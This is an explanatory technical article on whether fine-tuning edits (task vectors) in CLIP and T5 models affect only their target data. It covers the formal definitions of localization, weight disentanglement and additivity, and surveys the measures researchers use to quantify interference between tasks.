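# Function localization in fine-tuned networks: whether edits affect only their target data, and why vision and language models differ

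## What is a fine-tuned edit, and on which models and tasks is it tested?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, a developer runs a huge, general dataset, such as captioned pictures or web text, through the network, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that starts from the pre-trained weights and uses data from one task, such as telling traffic signs apart. The network gets better at that task, but its behavior on unrelated inputs may also change, because it uses the same weights to process every input. Function localization means that the edit made by fine-tuning changes the network's output only on the task's own inputs.

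Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it less accurate on others. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, separately on eight narrow tasks. They then tested the resulting models on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The original model classified 63.4% of ImageNet correctly. The fine-tuned models averaged 48.2%, and the one trained on traffic signs scored 39.1%. A larger version of CLIP lost far less accuracy, going from 75.5% to 72.6%.

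People who edit a model usually test only the task they meant to change, so they may not notice damage to another skill until someone relies on it. Merging several edits combines their side effects in one model, and unlearning a harmful or private skill is of little use if the model also loses ordinary skills.

### Task vectors: adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco and colleagues treat the result of fine-tuning as an object that one can store, scale and combine. Write θ₀ for the full list of pre-trained weights and θₜ for the same list after fine-tuning on task t. The task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

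τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

If one weight stood at 0.50 after pre-training and fine-tuning moved it to 0.53, its entry in the task vector is 0.03. Anyone who has both sets of weights can compute the vector, without the training data and without any further training. To apply the edit, one multiplies the vector by a scaling coefficient α and adds it to the pre-trained weights:

θ_new = θ₀ + α τₜ

When α is 1, this gives the fine-tuned model, and when α is 0, it gives the pre-trained one. Values in between give models on the straight line between them.

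To combine skills by addition, one fine-tunes separate copies of the same pre-trained model on different tasks, sums their task vectors, and adds the scaled sum to θ₀. This gives a single model of the original size that should handle all the tasks. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors of two image tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models. When they added all eight vectors, their best merged model kept 91.2%.

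Subtraction removes a skill. The new weights are θ₀ − α τₜ, so the weight in the example above would fall to 0.47 at full strength, away from the value that helped with the task. To check whether the edit harms other skills, researchers also measure accuracy on a control task, which should stay nearly the same. For the image models, the control task is ImageNet. Averaged over the eight tasks, subtraction lowered the largest CLIP model's accuracy on the task to be forgotten from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Some of the ImageNet drop comes from the procedure, which picks the largest α that keeps at least 95% of the control accuracy. A random vector of the same size, applied in the same way, lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the task wrong, lowered target accuracy to 3.9% but also reduced ImageNet accuracy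 to 16.3%.

Subtraction also worked on GPT-2 Large, a text generator. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

Researchers normally choose α by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. They use the same α for every vector in a sum, and the best value tends to fall as more vectors are added. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found that a language model did best with α between 0.9 and 1 when they added two task vectors, and with 0.5 when they added seven. With seven, each vector is therefore added at half strength, which is one reason a merged model can perform worse than the specialists.

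None of this arithmetic works on arbitrary pairs of models. Two networks trained separately from scratch can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so adding their weights position by position combines the weights of unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model keep the order they inherited. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) give this as the reason such copies merge much better than separately trained models.

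Both operations are used in the hope that each vector acts only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) defined this property formally in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* and tested it on the same eight image tasks. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) ran their tests on those image tasks and seven text tasks. Most of the evidence on localization comes from these two sets of tasks and the two families of models used with them.

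### The vision test bed: CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training made the lists for an image and its own text more similar, and the lists for mismatched images and text less similar.

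This makes it possible to classify pictures without training a classifier. One puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class name]", runs these phrases through the text encoder, and stores the resulting lists of numbers. The predicted class is the one whose list is closest in direction to the picture's list. The wording of the template matters, and Radford and colleagues got better results on satellite pictures when the phrase mentioned a satellite photo.

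A model's zero-shot accuracy on a dataset is its accuracy before any fine-tuning on that dataset. It is the natural baseline for measuring side effects, since an edit that affects only its own task should leave zero-shot accuracy on every other task unchanged.

Ilharco and colleagues froze the text-based classifier and fine-tuned only the image encoder, so the task vector describes only the encoder. This setup is well suited to studying side effects because an encoder fine-tuned on cars can be tested on the satellite pictures with the satellite classifier unchanged. Any change in accuracy must then come from the edit to the encoder.

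The tests use three encoders, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. ViT stands for vision transformer, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the side length in pixels of the square patches the network divides an image into. Iurada and colleagues measured average zero-shot accuracies of 47.7%, 55.8% and 65.5%, respectively, across the eight datasets.

The accuracies in the table are for ViT-B/32 and come from Ilharco and colleagues. The class counts for EuroSAT, GTSRB, MNIST and RESISC45 come from Radford and colleagues, and the 397 in SUN397 is its class count.

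| Dataset | What the model must tell apart | Classes | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | makes and models of car | 196 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 44.1 | 78.7 |
| EuroSAT | land use in satellite images | 10 | 45.9 | 98.6 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32.5 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 48.7 | 99.6 |
| RESISC45 | scenes seen from above | 45 | 60.7 | 95.0 |
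| SUN397 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 397 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| SVHN | digits in photographs of house numbers | 10 | 31.5 | 97.2 |

Random guessing would score 10% on the ten-class datasets and about 0.3% on SUN397. The pre-trained model scores far above chance on every dataset, and three times chance even on SVHN, where it does worst. Fine-tuning adds from 12 points on SUN397 to 66 on GTSRB.

Some of the eight tasks are more closely related than others. Ilharco and colleagues compared the directions of the task vectors and found most pairs close to perpendicular, which they suspect is why the vectors can be added with so little interference. The exceptions were MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, which all involve reading digits, and EuroSAT and RESISC45, which both contain images taken from above. In earlier work, applying the MNIST vector sometimes raised accuracy on SVHN, which is also a side effect,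 though a beneficial one.

### The language test bed: T5

T5 is a family of language models from Google that take text as input and produce text as output. They are pre-trained largely by filling in missing stretches of text. Yadav and colleagues put together a test bed that applies T5 to seven datasets, using the Base and Large sizes. Iurada and colleagues follow this test bed and add the Small size.

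The model answers each question by rank classification, without a separate classifier. The researcher supplies a short list of permitted answers as text, the model assigns a probability to each, and the most probable one counts as its answer. The length of the list determines the score that random guessing would reach.

The accuracies below are those of Yadav and colleagues, in percent.

| Dataset | Question put to the model | Answer options | T5-Base zero-shot | T5-Base fine-tuned | T5-Large zero-shot | T5-Large fine-tuned |
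|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | science questions that combine two facts | 8 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 14.3 | 98.9 |
| WikiQA | does this sentence answer the question? | 2 | 76.2 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| QuaRTz | how does one quantity change with another? | 2 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 54.1 | 87.8 |
| PAWS | do two similarly worded sentences mean the same? | 2 | 49.9 | 94.3 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
| Story Cloze | which ending fits the story? | 2 | 48.1 | 84.7 | 54.1 | 90.8 |
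| Winogrande | which of two nouns fills the blank? | 2 | 50.0 | 64.1 | 49.3 | 74.7 |
| WSC | does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 2 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 79.2 |

Six of the seven datasets offer two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. On PAWS, QuaRTz, Story Cloze and Winogrande, pre-trained T5-Base is within four points of that, and T5-Large within six. The higher zero-shot scores on WikiQA and WSC may not reflect ability at the task, since a model that happens to favor the more common answer will score above 50% on an unbalanced dataset. On QASC, where guessing would score 12.5%, T5-Base is above that level and T5-Large is close to it. Iurada and colleagues report that average zero-shot accuracy falls slightly with model size, from 55.7% for T5-Small to 53.5% for Base and 51.7% for Large, whereas CLIP's rose steeply.

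Fine-tuning raises most of these scores substantially, but T5-Base barely improves on WSC, from 61.1% to 62.5%. Every WSC score that Yadav and colleagues report for the two T5 models is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests a test set of 72 questions. If so, T5-Base answered only one more question correctly after fine-tuning.

For subtraction, Iurada and colleagues use ImageNet as the control task for CLIP, as earlier work did. For T5 they use RTE, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Before editing, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 63.3% to 75.5% across the three model sizes. All three T5 models score between 45% and 46% on RTE, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between its two possible answers.

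The two models are also fine-tuned differently. CLIP's image encoder is trained for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 images. T5 is trained for up to 75,000 steps on batches of 1,024 examples, stopping early if progress stalls. Its learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is ten times as high as CLIP's. Any comparison between the two therefore reflects differences in training as well as the difference between images and text.

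### Old models, still in use

T5 (2019) and CLIP (2021) are old for this field, but they remain the standard test beds for this question. They are small enough to fine-tune many times, and researchers can compare a new method with earlier ones dataset by dataset. Like Iurada and colleagues, *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (2025) uses T5-Base and T5-Large on the same seven text datasets. Research on merging in general has moved on to larger models. Song and Zheng's survey lists the open models that merging researchers commonly start from. All are language models, ranging from Meta's LLaMA (2023) to Qwen3 (2025), and the list includes neither T5 nor CLIP.

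## What does it mean for an edit to affect only its target data?

A precise definition of function localization must specify which inputs count as the target and, when a model has several edits, which model to compare against.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe a task by the set of inputs that can occur in it, how often each one occurs, and the right answer for each. The set of possible inputs is the task's data support, written Dₜ. For the traffic-sign task, the support contains every picture that the dataset's collectors could have collected, however rare the sign and whether or not the picture made it into the dataset.

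Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. For an image classifier, this is a list of scores, one per class. The task vector τₜ has the property of function localization if

f(x; θ₀ + α τₜ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside Dₜ

The equation must hold for every scaling coefficient α the user might choose, including negative values if the user wants to subtract the vector. It compares outputs, which is stricter than comparing accuracies. If an edit for traffic signs changes one wrong answer about a satellite picture to another, accuracy stays the same but localization fails.

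### Several edits in one model

Localization concerns one vector added to the pre-trained model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues wanted a condition for merged models, and they defined it for k tasks whose supports do not overlap. A network has the task arithmetic property if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₖτₖ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for x in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₖτₖ) = f(x; θ₀) for x outside every support

On traffic signs, the merged model must behave exactly like a model that received only the traffic-sign edit. On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it must behave like the pre-trained model. Both conditions must hold for every combination of coefficients in a chosen set.

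Weight disentanglement expresses the same requirement as a sum of separate functions:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₖτₖ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + gₖ(x; αₖτₖ)

Each gₜ must be zero outside Dₜ, and g₀ must be zero inside every support, so only one term can be nonzero at any input. On Dₜ that term is gₜ, which supplies the whole output, including whatever the pre-trained model could already do. Since gₜ depends on τₜ alone, changing the other coefficients does not affect the output on Dₜ. The network need not be linear, even though the formula is a sum, because each gₜ can depend on its own vector in any way.

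Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also give a shorter version, in which the property holds if adding τₜ does not change the output outside Dₜ. This version is correct if it covers adding τₜ to a model that already includes any of the other vectors. If it covers only adding τₜ to the pre-trained model, it describes localization, which is a weaker property.

Additivity is a different property again. Two vectors are additive if the effect of adding both equals the sum of their separate effects:

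f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) + f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) − f(x; θ₀)

The last term is there because the two terms before it both include the pre-trained output. The equation does not include data supports, so two vectors can be additive even if each one disturbs the other's task.

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) uses this equation to predict the output of a merged language model. It runs the model with each vector alone, combines the two results, and compares this prediction with the merged model's actual output. A single vector's effect is often nonlinear, so doubling α does not double the change. The prediction includes this nonlinearity because each vector is run at the strength it has in the merged model, so any remaining gap comes from the interaction between the two vectors. The size of the gap depends on the input, so two vectors can be additive on one set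 of prompts and not on another.

Additivity also depends on what counts as the output. Zhu and colleagues add logits, the raw scores a language model gives possible next words before converting them to probabilities, and describe this as a choice. Suppose the pre-trained model gives one of two words a probability of 0.5, and each of two vectors alone raises it to 0.8. Adding the changes in probability would give 1.1, which is impossible, while adding the changes in logits gives a probability of about 0.94. Localization and disentanglement do not have this problem, because equal logits give equal probabilities.

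When the allowed coefficients include zero, disentanglement is equivalent to localization of every vector plus additivity. If τ₂ is localized, adding it alone does not change the output on D₁. If the vectors are also additive, the merged output on D₁ is therefore the output with τ₁ alone. Conversely, setting all coefficients but one to zero in the task arithmetic property shows that the remaining vector is localized, and additivity follows.

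### Two localized edits that interfere

A model with only two adjustable weights, p and q, shows why localization alone is not enough. Let its output be

f(x) = p·a(x) + q·b(x) + p·q·c(x)

Pre-training leaves both weights at 0, so the model outputs 0 for every input. Fine-tuning on task 1 changes only p, to 1, and fine-tuning on task 2 changes only q, to 1. With only the first edit the output is a(x), and with only the second it is b(x). If a(x) is zero outside D₁ and b(x) is zero outside D₂, both edits are perfectly localized.

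The merged model has p = q = 1 and outputs a(x) + b(x) + c(x). On D₁ it should output a(x), but it outputs a(x) + c(x). The c(x) term doesn't appear in either fine-tuned model's output, because each model has one weight at zero, which makes the product p·q zero. If c(x) is nonzero outside both supports, the merged model's output also changes on inputs that belong to neither task.

Real networks contain many such products. When one layer multiplies a signal by p and the next multiplies the result by q, that route contributes p·q times the signal to the output. If both weights start at zero, changing only one leaves that contribution at zero.

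The table shows one input in D₁, with a(x) = 2, for different values of b(x) and c(x). A positive output represents the correct answer to task 1.

| b(x) | c(x) | Only τ₁ added | Only τ₂ added | Both added | Properties at this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | τ₂ localized, not additive |
| −3 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | additive, τ₂ not localized |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | disentangled |
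| −3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 | neither additive nor localized |

In the top two rows, the merged model gives the same wrong output for different reasons. When b(x) is −3, testing the task 2 model on task 1 data reveals the fault before merging. The same test does not reveal it when c(x) is −3, so fine-tuned models that each pass can still interfere after merging.

In the bottom row, two faults happen to cancel at full strength but not at half strength, where the merged model outputs 0.25 and τ₁ alone would give 1. This is why the definition covers a set of coefficients rather than a single setting.

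Smaller coefficients weaken the interaction faster than they weaken the edits. If b(x) is 0 and c(x) is −3, and both vectors have strength α, the output is 2α − 3α². It is positive, and so correct, for any α between 0 and 2/3.

### When localization is enough

Linearizing a network removes the product terms. The linearized model is the first-order Taylor approximation of the network around θ₀. Writing L for its output, and leaving out the coefficients,

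L(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + τ₁·∇f(x; θ₀) + τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The dot product multiplies each entry of the task vector by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the results. In the two-weight model, linearization keeps p·a(x) + q·b(x) and drops p·q·c(x).

A linearized model is therefore always additive, so it only needs localization. If τ₂ is localized, the last term of the equation, τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀), is zero for every x in D₁, and the merged model gives the same output there as the model with τ₁ alone. The same argument works for task 2. For inputs outside both D₁ and D₂, both task terms are zero.

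Iurada and colleagues build their method on this condition. Without it, they write, the additive formula has only a "superficial" likeness to weight disentanglement. Their constraint requires each vector's term to be zero on the other tasks' data, but it doesn't cover inputs outside all of the tasks. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, proved that, for two tasks in a linearized model, such zero terms are equivalent to disentanglement on the tasks' own data. They extended the argument to inputs outside the tasks by requiring the terms to be zero there too.

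The product τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀) can be zero even if the edit changes weights that matter on D₁. If the output responds to two weights with strengths 0.2 and −0.1, and the edit changes those weights by 0.1 and 0.2, the contributions are 0.02 and −0.02, which cancel. In a real network, the contributions would have to cancel for every input in D₁ and every class score. The guarantee also applies only to the approximation, and the full network still has its product terms.

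### Where behavior changes and where a skill is stored

Researchers also use the word "localization" for a question about weights: which of them hold a skill that the model learned in fine-tuning? Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied this with RoBERTa-base, a text model with roughly 100 million weights, which they fine-tuned on 13 tasks. They copied a small selection of fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained model and left all other weights at their pre-trained values. In symbols, the grafted model is

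θ_graft = θ₀ + γ ⊙ τₜ

Here γ is a list with a one or a zero for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A graft is a task vector with most entries set to zero. To choose γ, the researchers began with the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection over 100 training steps so that the grafted model did well on the task. Keeping the weights that had changed most, without this adjustment, worked much worse.

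Grafting about 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task with the larger of two training-set sizes. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the graft scored 92.4% and the full fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the scores were 84.7% and 88.0%. Guessing would get about 50% on QNLI, so by the stricter measure of improvement over guessing, the graft kept about 91%.

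How compactly a model stores a skill depends on how it was trained. These results come from plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues instead fine-tuned on single tasks with AdamW, the more common training algorithm, they found no small graft that worked well unless they penalized the total movement of the weights.

A skill stored in a few weights can still affect many inputs, because the network uses the same weights for every input. Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks together and found a set of weights for each task, with very little overlap between the sets. But grafting the weights for one sentiment task also improved another sentiment task, and the weights for QNLI helped the model recognize duplicate questions, perhaps because both tasks contain questions. They also trained on MPQA, a sentiment task built from news articles, and evaluated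 on reviews. The graft did at least 5% better than the full fine-tuned model, so limiting the edit to a few weights made it more useful outside its own data.

In the two-weight model, an extreme case, each task is stored in its own weight, but the tasks still interfere through the product p·q. Conversely, an edit can change all of a network's weights and still affect only its target data, if the effects of those changes cancel on other tasks' inputs.

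### Where the definition fits badly

The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. A photograph of a car parked outside a motel could appear both in Cars, where the model must name the make, and in SUN397, where it must name the scene. CLIP's image encoder produces one output for the photograph. The task arithmetic property would require this output to match the outputs of both the Cars-only model and the SUN397-only model, which is impossible if those two differ.

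Even tasks with no inputs in common may depend on the same parts of the network. Liu and colleagues consider an ideal case in which each task uses its own features, meaning patterns that the network detects within a layer. Fine-tuning on task 2 then hardly changes the weights behind task 1's features, and the output on task 1's data does not depend on task 2's features. Every product in τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀) has a factor close to zero, so the linearized model is disentangled. However, Liu and colleagues expect real tasks to share features, and both factors are usually nonzero for a shared feature. Winogrande and WSC, two of the seven text tasks used with T5, both require working out what a word or a blank in a sentence refers to, so a model probably uses some of the same features for both.

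Shared features can also let an edit improve accuracy on data outside its target, and oddly, such an edit fails the definition. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, randomly split the classes of each of nine image datasets in half. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on one half, added the scaled task vector to the pre-trained weights, and tested the result on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose on all nine datasets, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, it rose from 79.9% to 87.2%.

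They also trained on one dataset and tested on a related one, for eight pairs of datasets, and accuracy on the second dataset rose in seven of them. Training on one set of traffic signs raised accuracy on another, GTSRB, by 19.2 points. The exception was training on EuroSAT, which lowered accuracy on RESISC45, another dataset of scenes from above, by 1.3 points. If each dataset has its own support, both results violate localization, and the gain is a much larger violation than the loss. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the encoder to count objects in pictures with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 of them, and accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%. Few users would want an edit that taught the model to count only the numbers of objects in its training pictures.

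A researcher could reasonably define the support more broadly, to include all pictures of objects to be counted, if they fix the boundary before testing. Otherwise, they could expand it afterwards to include whatever inputs the edit affected, and every edit would pass. If the support contains all possible inputs, any vector counts as localized. The boundary is especially hard to draw for chat models, because they accept any text and narrow training sometimes has broad effects on them.

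Another option is to require only that accuracy on other tasks does not fall, which was Ilharco and colleagues' aim. This suits adding a skill better than removing one, because an edit that helps related data when added may harm the same data when subtracted. In a linearized model, subtracting the edit exactly reverses the change in output that adding it makes.

Finally, localization doesn't show whether the edit works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly disentangled and still do badly on its tasks. The simplest example is a task vector of zeros, which leaves the model unchanged. Iurada and colleagues find the same problem in their own method, which sets an upper limit on how much an edit can change the output. The limit is zero if training updates no weights, or only weights that don't influence the output, and in both cases the model has learned nothing. A localization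 result therefore means little without the edited model's accuracy on the task it was supposed to learn.

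## How is interference between tasks measured?

Weight disentanglement requires equal outputs on every possible input and at every allowed coefficient, which nobody can check in full. Researchers instead run a few models on a sample of test inputs and compare the results. They use six measures, which differ in the models compared and what counts as a change.

An invented example shows how some of these measures work. A researcher fine-tunes a pre-trained image model on task A and, separately, on task B, then adds both task vectors to the pre-trained model at full strength to make a merged model. The researcher tests all four models on 100 images from each task. The table gives the number of correct answers.

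| Model | Correct on task A | Correct on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 50 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned on A | 90 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned on B | 45 | 80 |
| Merged | 84 | 80 |

### Disentanglement error

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed this measure along with their definition of weight disentanglement. For two tasks and a pair of coefficients, it is the sum of two averages:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = e₁ + e₂

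e₁ = average over task 1 inputs of dist( f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) )

e₂ = average over task 2 inputs of dist( f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) )

The distance is 1 if the two models' top answers differ and 0 if they agree. Each average is therefore the share of predictions on one task that change when the researcher adds the other task's vector, and the error ranges from 0 to 2. Computing the error requires the models' predictions but not the correct answers. Iurada and colleagues print the formula with α₁τ₁ as the single edit in both averages, which looks like a mistake. As printed, the formula would compare the merged model with the task 1 model on task 2's data, so the error would be large whenever the task 2 edit worked.

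In the example, the merged model and the model fine-tuned on A give different answers to 12 of task A's 100 images. Eight answers go from right to wrong, two from wrong to right, and two from one wrong class to another. On task B, the merged model and the model fine-tuned on B differ on five answers. Two go from right to wrong, two from wrong to right, and one from one wrong class to another. The disentanglement error is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

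Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues calculate the error for 20 evenly spaced values of each coefficient, from −3 to 3, using 2,048 random test images from each dataset. They plot the 400 results as a heatmap, with one coefficient on each axis and lighter colors for lower error. The pre-trained model is at the center, both coefficients are positive in the upper right quarter, and both are negative in the lower left. The whole map would be light if the vectors were fully disentangled. The maps for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder have a light patch around the center, and the error rises once both coefficients exceed 1.

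When α₂ is zero, the two models compared in e₁ are identical, so the whole error comes from e₂. It equals the share of task 2 predictions that change when τ₁ alone is added to the pre-trained model. The map's two center lines, where one coefficient is zero, therefore measure localization, while the rest of the map also measures how the two vectors interact.

A red box marks coefficients from 0 to 1, the range researchers search when they merge models. If the 20 values include both −3 and 3, only three fall inside that range (about 0.16, 0.47 and 0.79). The box then contains 9 of the 400 cells, and none represents adding both vectors at exactly full strength. A map can therefore look mostly light or mostly dark because of coefficients outside this range.

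The results also depend on which task pairs are compared. Iurada and colleagues show maps for two of the 28 possible pairs among eight image tasks, and two of the 21 among seven text tasks. The measure cannot detect interactions that occur only when three or more vectors are combined.

How often a model's answers change depends partly on how confident it is. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined this in multiple-choice tests by reordering the answer options rather than editing the model's weights. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's top two options had nearly equal probabilities. In the median case, the gap between those probabilities was smaller for a question whose answer changed than for a stable question 85% of the time. The same is probably true of task vectors, so a confident model could have a low disentanglement error even if the added vector shifted its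 scores considerably. The paper also notes that a low rate of change does not imply high accuracy, since a model can keep giving the same wrong answer.

### Cross-task accuracy ratios

To test localization directly, Iurada and colleagues run every fine-tuned model on every task. They arrange the results in a matrix with one row per fine-tuned model and one column per test set. The entry for the model fine-tuned on task s and tested on task t is

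R(s, t) = accuracy on t of f(x; θ₀ + τₛ) / accuracy on t of f(x; θ₀)

The diagonal shows how much each model improved on its own task. All other entries should equal 1 if the edits are localized. There are 56 of these for the eight image tasks and 42 for the seven text tasks. The invented example gives this matrix:

| Model | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on A | 1.80 | 1.00 |
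| Fine-tuned on B | 0.90 | 1.33 |

Fine-tuning on B reduced the model's accuracy on A by a tenth. After fine-tuning on A, the accuracy ratio on B was 1.00, which means only that both models got 60 answers right. Fine-tuning may still have changed individual answers. If it made six correct answers wrong and six wrong answers correct, it changed 12 predictions without changing the ratio.

The ratio also depends on the starting accuracy. Losing five percentage points gives a ratio of 0.84 on SVHN, where the pre-trained ViT-B/32 scores 31.5%, and 0.92 on SUN397, where it scores 63.2%. If the pre-trained model's accuracy is already near chance, further damage can hardly lower the ratio, which complicates comparisons between CLIP and T5.

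Iurada and colleagues use lighter colors for higher ratios and interpret light cells as little interference. A gain on another task therefore looks like little interference, although it violates localization just as a loss does. Because each row shows the effect of one vector alone, the matrix doesn't measure interactions between vectors.

### Normalized accuracy

Normalized accuracy measures how much of each specialist's performance remains after merging. For T tasks it is

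(1/T) · Σₜ [ accuracy on t of f(x; θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τ_T)) / accuracy on t of f(x; θ₀ + τₜ) ]

In the example, the merged model scores 84% on A, compared with the specialist's 90%, and matches the specialist's 80% on B. Its normalized accuracy is the average of the two ratios, 84/90 and 80/80, which is 96.7%. This average reflects the six-point net loss on A but not the five changed predictions on B, because they left accuracy on B unchanged.

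Iurada and colleagues describe the denominator as the accuracy of the fine-tuned model before merging, but their formula also scales the single vector in the denominator by α. When α is small, the scaled-down edit usually produces a model that is less accurate on its task, and dividing by this lower accuracy raises the score.

The natural baseline for normalized accuracy is the unedited pre-trained model's score, which is above zero because the model can already do part of each task. This baseline is about 55% for ViT-B/32 on the eight image tasks, calculated from the accuracies that Ilharco and colleagues measured. For T5-Base on its seven text tasks, it is about 67%, calculated from the accuracies of Yadav and colleagues.

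Researchers usually report the score at the best α, which hides much of the interference. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) reports results for adding all eight vectors to ViT-B/32 with and without tuning α. The merged model's normalized accuracy was 20.5% at full strength, far worse than with no edit at all, and 78.0% at the best α. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.9% and 80.4% for the same test. The two papers' results differ by about 12 points at full strength but by only 2.4 points after tuning, so the tuned score is easier to reproduce. However, it reflects the best available compromise between learning the tasks and avoiding interference, and different mixtures of the two can produce the same score.

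Average accuracy without normalization depends even more on how well each specialist learned its task. Suppose the model fine-tuned on A had reached only 60 correct answers instead of 90, and merging had changed nothing on either task. Normalized accuracy would be 100%, but the merged model would average 70 correct answers per task, compared with 82 in the original example.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found such a reversal when they applied the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 to the linearized model, a method called post-hoc linearization. With all eight vectors added, the linearized model's average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary network. But the linearized specialists were less accurate to begin with, and the merged model kept more of their accuracy, so its normalized accuracy was higher, at 81.9% compared with 76.5%.

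### Subtraction with a control task

A localized vector should also be easy to subtract without harming other skills. For each task, researchers subtract the vector at strengths from 0 to 1 and look for the lowest accuracy on that task, on the condition that

accuracy on the control task of f(x; θ₀ − ατₜ) ≥ 0.95 · accuracy on the control task of f(x; θ₀)

The results are then averaged over all tasks. ViT-B/32 starts with 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, and the lowest accuracy allowed is about 60.2%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with two linearized alternatives, and all three ended with a control accuracy between 60.3% and 60.8% because the rule lets each method subtract until it nears the limit. The informative figure is the accuracy on the task to be forgotten, which ranged from 10.9% to 24.0%. A lower value means the method removed more of the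 skill before reaching the limit.

Without the limit, the most damaging edit could look like the best one. When Yoshida and colleagues subtracted ordinary task vectors from ViT-B/32 at full strength, target accuracy fell to 10.9%, but ImageNet accuracy also fell, to 44.7%. With the limit, the same vectors gave 24.0% target accuracy and 60.7% ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2 small, a text generator, they used perplexity on encyclopedia text as the control and chose the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 of its original value.

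The test checks only the target task and the control task. Subtracting the traffic-sign vector might ruin a model's ability to read handwritten digits without changing the score. The test also allows damage of up to 5% on the control task. This limit offers little protection if the control accuracy starts near chance, as T5's does on RTE.

### Activation distance

The measures so far use only a model's final answers. An alternative is to compare its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, do this for the last hidden layer. Writing h(x; θ) for its list of d activations, the distance for one input is

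(1/d) · ‖h(x; θ₀ + τₜ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean squaring the change in each activation and adding up the squares, so the result is the average squared change. Sommariva and colleagues compute it for training examples from the model's own task and from the other tasks, and plot both sets of distances as histograms. If the edit is localized, the distances for examples from the other tasks cluster near zero, and those for the model's own task are clearly larger.

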